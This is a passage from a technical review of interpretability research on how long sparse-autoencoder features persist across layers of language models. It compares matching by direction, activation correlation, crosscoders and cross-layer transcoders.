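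The two studies' results for Gemma can both be correct, though they seem to contradict each other. By the 0.3 criterion, more than 95% of latents have a match at most steps after layer 2, but GPT-4o mini rarely judged partners to have the same meaning before about layer 10. A latent's match at 0.3 may have a different meaning, one-to-one assignment may pair the latent with something other than that match, and the descriptions may be poor. Cho and colleagues also scored how similar the descriptions of paired latents were. In GPT-2 small, the average score was 0.68 for pairs with very similar directions and 0.16 for pairs with low similarity. In Gemma, the scores were 0.61 and 0.32. A close match in direction is therefore good evidence of a shared meaning, but a match that only just passes the threshold is not.

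The shared seed could also have raised the match rates in Gemma's later layers. It cannot explain them entirely, because the SAEs for layers 0 and 1 had the same seed, yet 82.8% of latents were below 0.3 between those two layers.

### Why the subspace scores disagree with the match rates

To compare dictionaries as a whole, Cho and colleagues took the 50 dimensions in which each layer's decoder vectors vary most. They then calculated the angles $\theta_i$ between the two 50-dimensional subspaces at neighbouring layers and averaged the cosines:

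$$\text{alignment} = \frac{1}{50}\sum_{i=1}^{50}\cos\theta_i$$

The score is 1 if the subspaces are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular. Two random 50-dimensional subspaces would score about 0.22 in the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small and about 0.125 in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B. The score of 0.26 between layers 0 and 1 of GPT-2 is therefore barely above chance. Gemma's later scores of 0.34 to 0.51 are about three to four times what chance would give.

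From layer 2 onwards, GPT-2's main subspaces are nearly identical from layer to layer, but 30% to 40% of its latents have no match between most neighbouring layers. In Gemma, also from layer 2 onwards, almost every latent has a match, but the subspaces agree only partly.

The GPT-2 pattern is possible because a subspace can stay the same while the individual directions inside it change. For example, if one dictionary has latents at 0 and 90 degrees in a plane and the next has latents at 45 and 135 degrees, both span the same plane, so the alignment is 1, but no latent has a partner with a similarity above 0.71. In 50 dimensions, the similarities can be much lower. Gerasimov and colleagues found that this can happen between two SAEs for the same layer. On synthetic data whose known features occupied only a few dimensions, SAEs with different seeds recovered the same subspace but divided it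 into different latents. Some of the unmatched latents in GPT-2 may have the same explanation, in which case the model's representation persists and the dictionaries only divide it differently.

The alignment score also uses only 50 dimensions, which are 6.5% of the stream in GPT-2 small and 2.2% in Gemma 2 2B, so latents that lie mostly outside them can change without affecting the score. This could also explain the Gemma pattern, since latents can keep their partners in the other 2,254 dimensions. The top 50 may also be unstable. If the 50th and 51st dimensions are almost equally important, a small change in the dictionary can swap them and lower the alignment. Cho and colleagues do not report how much of the decoder vectors' variation the 50 dimensions capture, so it is unclear how much this matters.

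The match rate is the more relevant measure for individual features, despite its lenient threshold. The subspace score is better at detecting wholesale change, and both measures show such a change between layers 0 and 1.

### Matching by activations

In *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024) compared activations instead of directions. They used the same public SAEs for GPT-2 small and recorded every latent's activation on 10 million tokens. For each pair of latents at neighbouring layers, they calculated the Pearson correlation, which is 1 if the two activations always rise and fall in proportion. They also tried the cosine similarity of the latents' directions but found it less useful on its own.

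Balcells and colleagues counted a latent as passed through if some latent at the next layer had a correlation of at least 0.95 with it. One latent for words like "panic" was passed through at every step from layer 0 to layer 5. But more than half of the latents appeared or disappeared at each layer, and in the later layers this rose to 80%. They suggest that early layers may build up features that the model uses later and then drops.

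This result shows much less persistence than the 60% to 70% that have a match by cosine similarity, although the dictionaries are the same. The strict threshold probably explains much of the difference. Suppose a latent fires on 100 tokens, and its successor fires equally strongly on the same 100 and on 20 others. If both are rare, their correlation is about $100/\sqrt{100 \times 120}$, or 0.91, so the latent would count as having disappeared despite this overlap. A cosine threshold of 0.3 is too lenient, so the share of features that persist from one layer to the next in GPT-2 small probably lies between the two results.

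A latent can also disappear because the next layer's SAE failed to learn its feature. Balcells and colleagues tested this by examining that SAE's error, the part of the residual stream missing from its reconstruction. If the SAE had missed a feature that was still present, the error should contain more of the old latent's decoder direction when that latent was strongly active. They found no such increase and concluded that the features probably no longer existed at the next layer, perhaps because they had split or merged.

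The test makes it unlikely that the next SAE missed these features, but it does not show that the model deleted them. If the next SAE represents an old feature through two or three of its own latents, its reconstruction includes the old direction, which therefore does not appear in the error. The information would persist even though no single latent matched.

One-to-one matching cannot represent some of the relationships found between latents at different layers. For example, a latent at layer 2 responds to the word "evidence" in law, economics and science, while a related latent at layer 4 responds only to evidence in court. Another latent at layer 2, for mentions of Estonia, fires almost only when two layer 1 latents are both active, one for places in the Baltic region and one for names linked to Estonia.

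The "panic" latents also show that descriptions can be unreliable. The latents at layers 3 and 4 have a correlation of 0.99, but one description mentions "fear or distress" and the other "a sense of urgency or crisis". A judge who sees only the descriptions might not recognise that the latents represent the same feature, so the SAME verdicts for Gemma may understate how often meaning persists.

A high correlation between latents at neighbouring layers doesn't prove that one causes the other. When Balcells and colleagues set latents to zero and measured the change at the next layer, the effects were only weakly related to the correlations.

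### Training dictionaries to agree

In *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026) trained each layer's dictionary to predict which latents would be active in the next layer's dictionary, and how strongly. Because training rewards agreement between neighbouring dictionaries, a high score for them is not independent evidence that features persist. Kaneko and colleagues warn that their measures partly overlap with the training objective. Their comparison with ordinary SAEs is more useful for this question.

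For each latent, they multiplied its decoder vector by the encoder vector of every latent one layer up. Each product estimates how strongly the first latent would activate the second if the layer in between changed nothing. They then calculated the share of the total absolute value that came from the five strongest connections. For ordinary SAEs, this share was between 20% and 24% in all eight models they tested. With their training method, it averaged 54%.

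Neither figure is a match rate. Each GPT-2 small dictionary had 12,288 latents. If their encoder vectors were random and equally long, even a perfect partner would receive only about 0.3% of the total, because the thousands of tiny products with other latents add up. The actual shares are much higher, which may be partly because encoder vectors differ in length. A few latents with long encoder vectors would dominate the total for every latent in the layer below.

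Kaneko and colleagues also tested how well the latents' values before the TopK step at one layer predict those at the next. For ordinary SAEs, a linear prediction explained about 31% of the variance on average. It explained 32% in a control that used the unchanged stream in place of the next layer's, so the similarity of the streams is enough to account for the result. The latents' values before TopK are also a linear function of the stream, so this measure is weak evidence of whether individual latents have partners.

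A comparison in GPT-2 Large is more informative. Kaneko and colleagues took a partly trained set of dictionaries and continued training one copy to predict the next layer's stream and another to predict the next layer's latents, using the same amount of computation for each. The share of the five strongest connections was 31% in the first version and 55% in the second, but the unexplained variance in the predicted stream was nearly the same, at 13.7% and 14.2%. Dictionaries that describe the activations almost equally well can therefore differ greatly in how closely they correspond to the next layer. Some of the mismatch between ordinary SAEs probably arises in the same way, because nothing in their training favours latents that line up with those of their neighbours.

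## How many layers does a feature last?

The best estimate for language models is that a feature lasts about five layers. This estimate comes from the later layers of Gemma 2 2B and is based on whether descriptions of the paired latents still agree. Other methods give estimates from one layer to the whole model, partly because they measure different kinds of persistence. Most studies compare only neighbouring layers, and we can't work out how many layers a feature lasts from those match rates without assuming something about which features disappear.

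### One match rate, two very different lifespans

In GPT-2 small, Cho and colleagues found a counterpart for 60% to 70% of latents at most steps between layers. If every feature had a 65% chance of surviving each step, regardless of how long it had already lasted, then $0.65^{10}$, or about 1.3%, would remain after ten steps. The match rate would also be 65% at every step if 65% of the features at each layer were permanent and the other 35% lasted for only one layer before new ones replaced them. In that case, 65% of the original features would remain after ten steps.

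Comparing layers two steps apart would already separate these cases, since the match rate would be 42% in the first and 65% in the second. The difference matters less when match rates are very high. In Gemma 2 2B, fewer than 5% of latents lacked a counterpart at most steps after layer 2. Even if features disappeared independently at 5% per step, 60% would remain after ten steps and 31% after the 23 steps from layer 2 to the last layer. (That rate depends on a lenient similarity threshold of 0.3.)

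Gaps in the dictionaries can also make features look short-lived. Suppose the model keeps every feature, but each SAE has a 65% chance of learning any given one. Matching a feature layer by layer through ten successive layers would then succeed 1.3% of the time, while comparing the first and last layers directly would succeed 65% of the time. As with neighbouring layers, comparing two SAEs trained on the same layer with different seeds would show how much of the loss comes from the dictionaries.

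The similarity between a feature's directions in neighbouring layers doesn't determine how similar they are in distant layers. A cosine similarity of 0.95 between neighbouring layers corresponds to a turn of about 18 degrees. If a feature turns this much at every layer, always in the same plane, it is roughly perpendicular to its original direction after five layers and points the opposite way after ten. Turns in unrelated directions add up more slowly. If the feature doesn't turn at all, but each SAE estimates its direction with an independent error, the similarity can be 0.95 at any distance.

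### Matching distant layers in Gemma 2

Balagansky and colleagues tested longer distances in two ways. Their composed method follows a latent from partner to partner, one layer at a time. If $P^{(A\to B)}$ is the one-to-one pairing between the dictionaries of layers $A$ and $B$, the composed pairing is

$$P^{(A\to C)} \approx P^{(B\to C)}\,P^{(A\to B)}$$

Their direct method pairs the dictionaries of layers $A$ and $C$ without using those of the layers in between. They started from layers 10, 12 and 20 of Gemma 2 2B and matched each to all later layers. GPT-4o mini then compared the descriptions of the paired latents, scoring each pair 1 for different meanings, 2 for possibly similar meanings and 3 for the same meaning.

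The average score fell gradually with distance. Balagansky and colleagues say that similarity "remains significant for approximately five layers", but they don't specify what score counts as significant. Composed matching worked adequately over short distances, especially in later layers. Over longer distances it diverged from direct matching, which still found good matches in the later layers.

Some of the decline under composition probably comes from pairing errors. One wrong pairing sends the chain to an unrelated latent, and later steps are unlikely to bring it back. Even if every feature persisted, pairing 90% of latents correctly at each step would leave only 59% of chains correct after five steps and 21% after fifteen.

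The estimate of five layers is rough for other reasons too. Each experiment used about 100 judgements per layer, from 100 paths spanning 16 layers. That is enough to measure an average score to within about 0.2 points, but an average of 2 could mean that every pair was rated possibly similar, or that half were rated the same and half unrelated. The instructions to GPT-4o mini were also generous, with an example in which "data labeling and classification" and "observation and measurement in a scientific context" earned a 2. The paths starting at layer 20 provide little evidence about longer spans, since Gemma 2 2B has only five layers after it.

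The test measures whether a feature's meaning persists, and it covers only the part of the model where matching works well. Before about layer 10, even latents in neighbouring layers were rarely judged to have the same meaning, so the five-layer estimate doesn't apply to the whole model. All the SAEs also started from the same random seed, which may have made dictionaries from distant layers easier to match.

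Balagansky and colleagues also show example paths, including some from layer 10 to layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B. The length of these paths is not evidence that the features last 18 layers, because one-to-one matching always assigns each feature a match, even if the match is poor.

### Predicting a later layer from earlier latents

If features last, the latents active at one layer should be enough to approximate a later layer's activations. Balagansky and colleagues tested this by skipping layers and using matched latents to approximate the later activations. After layer 10, this raised the model's loss only slightly. The increase was smallest on ordinary web text, while performance on code fell at the last layer.

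The result depends on how sparse the SAEs are. Balagansky and colleagues compared five levels of sparsity at layers 20 and 21 and found that the matched latents approximated the next layer best when about 70 latents were active per token. The SAEs captured too little of the stream with fewer active latents, while with more than 100 it was harder to match them all correctly, and poor matches added noise.

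In the same experiment, replacing layer 20's decoder directions with those of their matched partners increased the loss more than using layer 20's own reconstruction as the input to the following layer. Balagansky and colleagues also replaced only the latents with the closest partners and kept the old directions for the rest. The closer they required the partners to be, the more of the next layer's variance they could generally explain. This suggests that some latents without a good partner still describe part of the next layer, and that matching alone would count them as lost too early.

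These tests cover a single step, so they don't show how quickly the approximation worsens over five or ten layers. The chained training method in *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* has the same limitation. Training starts with the last layer's dictionary and works back towards the input, but each dictionary learns to predict only the one directly above it.

### Using one layer's SAE on another layer

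Researchers can also test persistence without matching features, by training an SAE on one layer and measuring how well it reconstructs the activations of another. If the second layer uses the same directions, the SAE should still reconstruct its activations well.

Lawson and colleagues trained a separate sparse autoencoder (SAE) on each layer except the last of Pythia-70m, Pythia-160m and Pythia-410m, then tested the SAEs on other layers. Each SAE worked best on the layer it was trained on, while a multi-layer SAE performed more evenly across layers. A dictionary trained on a single layer therefore lacks some of what is needed to represent activations at other layers.

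In Pythia-410m, which has 24 layers, unexplained variance changed sharply between the SAEs trained on layer 4 and layer 5. Many features might begin or end there, but a few very large components of the stream could also cause such a jump, because they disproportionately affect unexplained variance. Lawson and colleagues call the change interesting but don't investigate its cause. The change shows that a single average lifespan could be misleading, since features might last for many layers on either side of a boundary with few crossing it.

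They also repeated the test on Pythia-70m with the tuned lens, which corrects for differences in coordinates between layers. The correction made the single-layer SAEs worse at reconstructing other layers.

Even when an SAE works on another layer, this is evidence about the dictionary as a whole, and mostly about its strongest features. The SAE can reconstruct a later layer fairly well using different latents from those active earlier on the same token, so individual features may last only a few layers even when reconstruction is good.

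### Chains of similar directions

Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, follow features through all 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B. Starting from one latent, they find the previous layer's latent with the most similar decoder direction, then repeat the search from there. They considered matching distant layers directly too difficult because meanings change so much with depth. In a single step from layer 14 to layer 15, this nearest-neighbour method approximated the next layer's activations better than one-to-one matching did.

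Every latent has a nearest neighbour, so a chain can always continue to layer 0. In one of their steering experiments (changing a model's output by adding or removing features), Laptev and colleagues cut chains wherever the similarity fell below 0.5. They do not report the typical length of the resulting pieces.

Laptev and colleagues describe one chain in detail. It starts from a latent for particle physics at layer 24 and covers every layer of the model. They mention two weak links, between layers 6 and 7 (similarity 0.30) and between layers 16 and 17 (0.48). A cut-off of 0.5 would break the chain into pieces of at most seven, ten and nine layers. The middle piece, layers 7 to 16, is the best supported, because they report high similarities after layer 7 and the descriptions of all ten latents concern particle physics. The description at layer 0, by contrast, is about neglect or care in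 family relationships.

The whole chain therefore spans many more layers than the feature lasts. The two ends of a chain can be dissimilar even if no link falls below the cut-off. If each link has a similarity of 0.5 and turns the feature in a direction perpendicular to the earlier turns, the similarity between the ends is 0.25 after two links and 0.002 after nine, which is no better than chance.

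Other chains also change meaning. One starts with latents about fashion and leads to a layer 12 latent for mentions of London. Another goes from latents about official meetings and agreements to one for weddings. Laptev and colleagues argue that the earlier latents still matter. In previous work by other researchers, strongly activating the London latent made the model write about fashion and exhibitions, which no one would have expected from the latent's description. The direction may retain part of an older meaning, or the London latent may have captured more than its short description covers.

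A chain of directions also doesn't show how many layers a feature stays active for on a given token. Laptev and colleagues examined 5,000 tokens from web pages, children's stories, mathematical texts and Python code. For each active latent, they checked whether its closest matches in the previous layer's stream, the attention output and the MLP output were active. The most common result was that none of the three was active. They suggest that sporadic activations or matching errors may be responsible.

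Chains can also end too early. Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026), in *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, looked for combinations in which a latent after layer 7 of Pythia-160M and a latent in layer 8's MLP output together predict a latent after layer 8. They then removed the MLP latent's contribution and counted the effect as strong if the predicted latent changed by at least two standard deviations. In 88% of the 38,125 strong cases, neither contributing latent had a similarity of 0.7 or more with the predicted one, and in 62% neither reached 0.4.

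A less complete test between layers 21 and 22 of Gemma 3 4B gave lower figures, 54% and 19%. These are percentages of combinations, not of features, and one latent can appear in many combinations. The main experiment also removed the MLP latent, not the one from the earlier layer, so it doesn't show that the earlier feature persisted in a new direction. But it shows that a latent with no close match in direction may still be related to what came before, so when a chain ends, the feature may have been transformed rather than lost.

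### A count of lifespans outside language models

*Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) counts how many layers features last in Geneformer, an 18-layer transformer trained on gene activity in single cells. This kind of count is missing for language models. The study compares the decoder directions of layer 0 latents with those of latents in every later layer. It finds that 98.2% of the layer 0 latents are present in at most three layers and the other 1.8% in four to ten.

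Only 2% to 3% of latents at any layer matched one at the adjacent layer. If each had a 3% chance of surviving every step, about 0.003% would last four layers or more, far below the observed 1.8%. If the layers counted are consecutive, a mix of a few long-lasting features and many brief ones describes Geneformer better than equal odds of survival for all. The result can't be applied to language models, whose match rates are generally much higher. Layer 0 is also an unusual starting point, since GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B also change most just after it.

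### Spans measured so far

The table sets these results beside the spans from other kinds of dictionary.

| Model | Criterion | Span |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, from layers 10, 12 and 20 | Descriptions of paired latents agree (Balagansky and colleagues) | About five layers |
| Gemma 2 2B, one chain | Similar direction at each step (Laptev and colleagues) | Ten layers in its best-supported part |
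| GPT-2 small, one latent | Activation correlation of at least 0.95 at each step (Balcells and colleagues) | Six layers |
| Pythia models | Same latent active on the same token (Lawson and colleagues) | Roughly one to six layers, converted from variance |
| Unnamed 18-layer model | Crosscoder decoder vector stays long (Lindsey and colleagues) | Most or all layers for many latents |
| Geneformer, from layer 0 | Similar direction, compared directly (*Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*) | At most three layers for 98.2% of latents |

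The crosscoder allows a feature's direction to change, which helps explain why its spans are the longest. The spans of six and ten layers come from individual examples that researchers chose to present, so they show that such spans are possible but not how common they are. None of the language-model studies in the table reports what share of features last five, ten or twenty layers. Measuring that would require comparing every pair of layers directly, preferably by activations as well as direction. The baseline would be the similarity between SAEs trained on the same layer with different seeds.

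## Which features last, and which are confined to a few layers?

How long a feature lasts depends most clearly on its depth. In the language models studied, most first-layer features are no longer recognisable in the second layer, while features in the middle of the network tend to last longer. There is weaker evidence that it also depends on what the feature represents. Features for names seem to last well, and those for digits and punctuation look short-lived in one study, but that study measured which layers a dictionary uses, not which layers contain the feature.

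### Features for a single word

Cho and colleagues looked for what they call single-token features, which are latents that respond to one word and its variants, such as "Manhattan", or "sovereign" and "sovereignty". In GPT-2 small, they took the 20 tokens that activate each latent most strongly. A latent passed if its second-highest activation was at most 70% of its highest, one word filled at least 60% of the 20 places, and that word was a whole word. For example, a latent with top activations of 10 and 6.5 would pass if "Manhattan" filled 13 of the 20 places.

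Only 364 of the 294,912 latents passed the tests for single-word features. Of these, 331 (91%) are in layer 0 and 17 are in layer 1, and no later layer has more than four. This suggests that single-word features are largely confined to the start of the network, but the tests are strict. Without the whole-word requirement, 4,227 latents pass, and Cho and colleagues do not say how those are spread over the layers.

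For Gemma 2 2B they report a much more even spread, with no layer holding more than 6% of the single-token latents. They conclude that the concentration in layer 0 is specific to GPT-2. However, the Gemma counts come from a different test, which compares each latent's decoder direction with the model's token embeddings. A latent passes if its direction is much closer to one token's embedding than to any other, and the cut-off allows at most 1% of the latents at each layer to pass. In Gemma 2 2B that limit is about 164 per layer, and the highest count in any layer is 157. The test therefore could not have shown a concentration like GPT-2's even if Gemma had one.

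### What a persistence score of 10.7 means

Cho and colleagues also scored how well latents keep their direction from one layer to the next:

$$Z = \frac{s - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $s$ is a latent's cosine similarity across the two layers, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the similarities between random pairs of vectors. A score of 3 means the similarity is three standard deviations above the mean for random pairs. From layer 0 to layer 1 of GPT-2 small, the average score was 10.7 for single-token latents and 4.0 for all others.

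The lower score may be no better than chance. If $s$ is the similarity to the closest latent at the next layer, as it seems to be, it is the highest of 24,576 similarities. The highest of that many random draws from a normal distribution is about four standard deviations above the mean. Most of the other latents in layer 0 may therefore have no real counterpart in layer 1, which would fit the 86.8% that lack a match at a similarity of 0.3.

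The single-token latents score above chance, but probably not by enough to count as surviving. Cho and colleagues report scores above 50 for some pairs deeper in the network. Similarity cannot exceed 1, so if random pairs average about 0.1, as their matching threshold implies, $\sigma$ must be below 0.018. If the same baseline holds at layer 0, the single-token latents' average score of 10.7 corresponds to a similarity of at most 0.29, an angle of at least 73 degrees, which falls just short of the threshold for a match.

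Part of the single-token latents' advantage may also come from a component they share. In layer 0, two single-token latents have an average similarity of 0.10, compared with 0.02 for two other latents. If layer 1 keeps some of that component, a single-token latent will score above random pairs even if layer 1 has no latent for its token. Pairs of unrelated single-token latents would have been a stricter baseline.

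Single-token directions persist through the first step better than other directions do, but the latents mostly don't continue as single-token latents, since layer 1 has only 17 of them. Cho and colleagues also find that single-token latents rotate less than other latents between layers 1 and 2, by a factor of 1.42. If they used the same strict tests there, that comparison includes only those 17 single-token latents.

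### Names in the middle layers

The best evidence that some single-word features last comes from deeper layers of GPT-2 small. Cho and colleagues found that the two descriptions in a pair were much more similar when the pair's persistence score was above 50 than when it was below 5 (0.68 against 0.16).

On manual inspection, most of the highly persistent pairs were for names such as "Cruz", "Matt" and "Scott", with latents at layers 5 and 6 responding to the same name. Yet only two latents at each of these layers pass the strict tests for single-token latents, so the name latents must satisfy some looser definition. This is another sign that the 91% figure understates how many word-level features exist beyond layer 0.

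Name latents may also make the link between direction and meaning look stronger than it is. Two descriptions that both mention "Cruz" will be very similar, while two descriptions of a subtle grammatical pattern may be worded differently even when the latents respond to the same thing. Comparing persistent and non-persistent pairs among name latents alone would remove this problem. Still, the result agrees with Yun and colleagues' finding that a direction for African names in BERT kept its meaning through the middle layers.

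### Concepts, digits and brackets

Demou and colleagues seem to find the opposite, with abstract features spread over many layers and surface features confined to one. Their examples come from a masked fmxcoder trained on layers 9 to 16 of Gemma 2 2B. With eight layers, functional coherence (how many layers a latent depends on) and norm coherence (how evenly it writes to them) both range from 1 to 8.

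| What the latent fires on | Functional coherence | Norm coherence |
|---|---|---|
| Verbs of advocacy ("lobbying", "pleaded") | 7.1 | 6.1 |
| Negative words ("regret", "gruesome") | 7.0 | 6.9 |
| US states and cities | 6.9 | 6.7 |
| Supernatural beings and powers | 6.7 | 7.4 |
| Digits | 1.0 | 5.8 |
| Short word fragments | 1.0 | 6.5 |
| Closing brackets and similar marks | 1.0 | 5.5 |

These examples come from the two extremes, so they don't show how strong the pattern is across all 16,384 latents. Demou and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to label latents in this dictionary, 3,319 as semantic and 4,153 as surface patterns, but they do not compare the functional coherence of the two groups. Moving from the standard crosscoder to the masked fmxcoder also increased the number of surface latents in three of the four models (from 2,948 to 5,934 in GPT-2 small), so wider reading across layers does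 not simply replace surface latents with conceptual ones.

There is a plausible reason why concept latents would read more layers. If each of eight layers gives a noisy indication that a word names a US state, and the errors are independent, averaging them reduces the error to about 35% of what it is at one layer. A digit may be so easy to recognise at a single layer that the others add nothing. In that case the digit latent would have a functional coherence of 1 even if all eight layers represented digits equally well. The decoder lengths are compatible with this, because the latent for digits has a norm coherence of 5.8, nearly the same as the 6.1 of the one for advocacy. (Long decoder vectors are weak evidence of persistence, but they give no support to the idea that digits disappear sooner.)

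### Why the two rankings need not conflict

Cho and colleagues' scores compare decoder directions in separately trained dictionaries, while functional coherence measures which layers a jointly trained encoder reads from. A latent can read from only one layer even if the feature it represents keeps the same direction in all of them. The results also cover different layers, since the scores of 10.7 and 4.0 are for the step out of layer 0, while Demou and colleagues covered only layers in the middle of each model.

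The two studies also cover different features. Cho and colleagues' whole-word test on GPT-2 excludes the fragments that appear among Demou and colleagues' surface patterns. A latent for US states and cities is close in content to latents for individual names, except that it covers many of them. Measuring both direction and functional coherence for the same latents at the same layers would show whether the findings conflict. Current evidence does not show that concepts outlast surface features, or the reverse.

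The evidence is clearer on which kind of feature starts first than on which kind lasts. Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder on the residual stream before an MLP block and on that block's output, with latents reading only from the stream. Some latents appeared only in the output, and these often represented a more general idea than the latents that fed them. For example, one responded to words that indicate uniqueness, while each of its inputs responded to a particular word, such as "special" or "exceptional", in particular contexts. Lindsey and colleagues call this anecdotal, but it fits what Yun and colleagues saw in BERT, where word meanings peaked in early layers and patterns across phrases peaked later.

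### The two ends of the network

Cho and colleagues explain the break after layer 0 as a shift from token identity to context, and the decoder directions are also consistent with this. In layer 0 of GPT-2 small, the directions of single-token latents have an average similarity of 0.67 to their word's embedding, compared with 0.39 for other latents. This alignment weakens with depth.

In the last layers, the model must turn its representations into a prediction of the next token. GPT-2 and Gemma use the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors and to score candidates for the next token. A direction close to the embedding of "Paris" could therefore mean "this token is Paris" in an early layer and "the next token is Paris" in a late one. Matching by decoder direction would pair the early latent with the late one even though their meanings differ.

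The counts from the embedding test suggest that latents for the current token may fade in the middle layers, with latents that predict the next token appearing later. In Gemma 2 9B, Cho and colleagues found 157 single-token latents at layer 4, a low of 42 at layers 25 and 26, and 141 at layer 41, the last. Gemma 2 2B has the same dip and recovery. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has separate input and output matrices, the count falls from 328 at layer 1 to one at layer 31. A test based on input embeddings would miss latents for the next token in Llama, so the lack of a recovery there is consistent with the late Gemma latents being predictions. Other differences between the models and their SAEs could also explain it.

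Deleting latents gives a similar contrast. Cho and colleagues subtracted a latent's contribution from the stream and measured how far the model's score for its token fell. In Gemma 2 2B, late latents had 13 to 30 times as much effect as early ones. In Llama, the effect was largest at layer 1 (−1.83) and shrank to −0.11 by layer 30, so late latents don't matter more in every model.

They also found that early deletions in the Gemma models disturbed later layers 4 to 16 times as much in total as late deletions did. Most of this difference could come from summing over more layers, because a layer in the first quarter of these models has roughly seven to nine times as many layers above it as one in the last quarter. The result therefore may not show that early features support much of what follows.

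### Do features begin and end in stages?

Researchers often describe a model's layers as a series of stages. *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Lee and colleagues, 2025) proposes four, which Demou and colleagues list as detokenisation, feature engineering, prediction ensembling and residual sharpening. Roughly, the model first assembles tokens into words and phrases, then builds features of the context, then turns these into candidate next tokens, and finally narrows the candidates down.

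The dictionary studies discussed so far were not designed to test this account, but their results are relevant to it. If most features were confined to one stage, match rates between neighbouring layers should fall at each of the three boundaries. In GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B, the only large fall is at the start. There is no sign of the second or third boundary, though the lenient matching threshold could hide a moderate change.

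The crosscoder results also favour gradual change. Most of Lindsey and colleagues' latents peaked at a particular layer, but many kept decoder vectors with large norms across most or all of the model. The crosscoder improved steadily as its window widened, with no bend in the trend at the width of a typical stage. The stages may describe what most of the model is doing at a given depth without limiting how long individual features last.

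### Long and short reach in cross-layer transcoders

Cross-layer transcoders offer another way to separate local features from far-reaching ones, because a latent can help predict the MLP outputs of many layers or only a few. In early experiments, Lindsey and colleagues found a mix of decoder-length patterns rather than one typical reach. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, developed the design and trained versions with up to 10 million latents on an 18-layer model and 30 million on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The predicted MLP output at layer $\ell$ is

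$$\hat{y}_\ell = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

where $a^{\ell'}$ contains the activations of the latents that read from layer $\ell'$.

A latent's position limits how many layers it can write to. In the 18-layer model, which has no MLP in its first layer, a latent that reads at the earliest MLP can write to 17 outputs, while one that reads at the last can write to only one. Ameisen and colleagues describe "output features", which promote a particular next token. For example, when the model completes the acronym for "National Digital Analytics Group", latents for the individual words feed latents that promote their first letters, and these feed one that promotes "DAG". If an output feature is near the end of the network, it can write to only a few layers whatever it represents, which matters when comparing it with other kinds of feature.

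Training also affects reach. For each latent, the sparsity penalty is

$$\lambda \tanh\left(c\,\lVert w_i\rVert\, a_i\right)$$

where $w_i$ joins all of the latent's decoder vectors into one long vector. Writing equally to 17 layers instead of one makes $w_i$ only 4.1 times as long, and the $\tanh$ function levels off, so the extra cost can be tiny. If the expression in brackets is 2 for a latent that writes to one layer, extending it to 17 raises the penalty by about 4%. A long reach may therefore reflect a cheap way to predict many outputs more than a lasting feature. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* blames the sparsity penalty for the missing intermediate steps in its toy model, though its authors said they were still working on more case studies to make the claim more robust.

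Reach can also depend on the token. Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026), in *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, studied models that divide an image into patches and add one extra token to collect information for classifying the whole image. The contributions came mostly from latents at the same layer for the patches, but from many earlier layers for the extra token. An average over all tokens would hide this difference.

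## Is a lasting feature carried along or written again at each layer?

A feature present at both layer 5 and layer 12 may be the same vector, still in the residual stream, or later blocks may have written it again. Both probably happen. MLP blocks often write something new in response to a feature already in the stream, and deleting an early feature usually changes the model's output. But nobody seems to have measured how much persistence comes from each source, and several results that look like evidence for one fit the other equally well.

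### Carrying, relaying and recomputing

Suppose a feature for French text has direction $a$ at layer 5. If no later block cancels it, the stream carries the vector along, so it is still part of the sum at layer 12. A block can also relay the feature by reading it along $a$ and writing it along a new direction $b$, with or without removing the original. Or a later block can recompute the feature from other information, such as the individual words, and would then write it even if layer 5 had not represented it.

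| | Direction at the later layer | Linear prediction from the earlier layer | Effect of deleting the feature early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carried | The same | Works | Missing from later layers |
| Relayed | Partly or wholly new | Works | Missing from later layers |
| Recomputed | The same or new | Works if the source information predicts it linearly | Comes back |

Comparing a feature's direction across layers can therefore distinguish carrying from relaying, and deleting the feature can distinguish recomputing from both. Linear prediction is the weakest test, although researchers have used it the most.

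An early feature that is only carried along can't stay prominent, because the residual stream grows. *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context* (2023) measured this growth in GPT-2 on sequences of random tokens. The average vector was about 11 times as long at layer 1 as at layer 0, and 110 times as long at the final layer. If later blocks leave a layer 0 vector unchanged, its share of the squared length falls to less than 0.01% of its starting value by the final layer. Random tokens are unusual input, and a few very long vectors could dominate the average. Still, if a layer 0 feature is prominent at the end of GPT-2, later blocks have probably strengthened it.

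### A crosscoder around one MLP block

Lindsey and colleagues looked for relaying within a single layer, using a crosscoder that covers both the residual stream before an MLP block and the block's output. Each latent has a decoder vector for each place, and the relative lengths of the two vectors indicate where the latent matters.

The latents fell into three clear groups. The first has decoder vectors almost entirely in the stream before the block, so the block writes little that varies with these latents. They are the best candidates for features that are carried along, at least past this block. The second group appears only in the block's output, and Lindsey and colleagues describe these latents as newly computed. The third appears in both places, as we would expect if the block relayed those features.

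Lindsey and colleagues counted a latent as shared if the output accounted for 30% to 70% of its decoder length, a range they call arbitrary. They then compared the two decoder directions of each shared latent. The similarity would be near 1 if the MLP block simply amplified these features and near −1 if it erased them. The similarities were positive on average but fairly low, and they varied widely. Lindsey and colleagues infer that MLP blocks relay many features without nonlinear modification but along a different axis, and suggest that this may be why feature directions drift across layers.

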